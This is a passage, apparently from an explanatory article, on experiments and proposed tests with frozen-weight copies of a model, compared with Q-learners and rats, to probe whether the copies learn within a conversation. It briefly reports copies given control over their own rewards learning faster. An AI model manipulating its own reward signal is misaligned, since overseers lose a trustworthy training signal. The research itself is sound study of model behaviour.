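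The partners therefore stopped giving an answer that no longer helped, but their weights were changing throughout, so a Q-learner could have done the same. Schulz was instead studying how quickly the copies would learn a new task afterwards. The copies with control over their rewards learned faster in all eight pairs.

As a final check in the proposed tests, the researchers could wait until a copy had switched to "sort" and then open a new conversation without the exchanges or the log. Because the weights would stay frozen, the copy should go back to using both tools equally, whereas a rat that has learned to dislike a food will usually still dislike it the next day.
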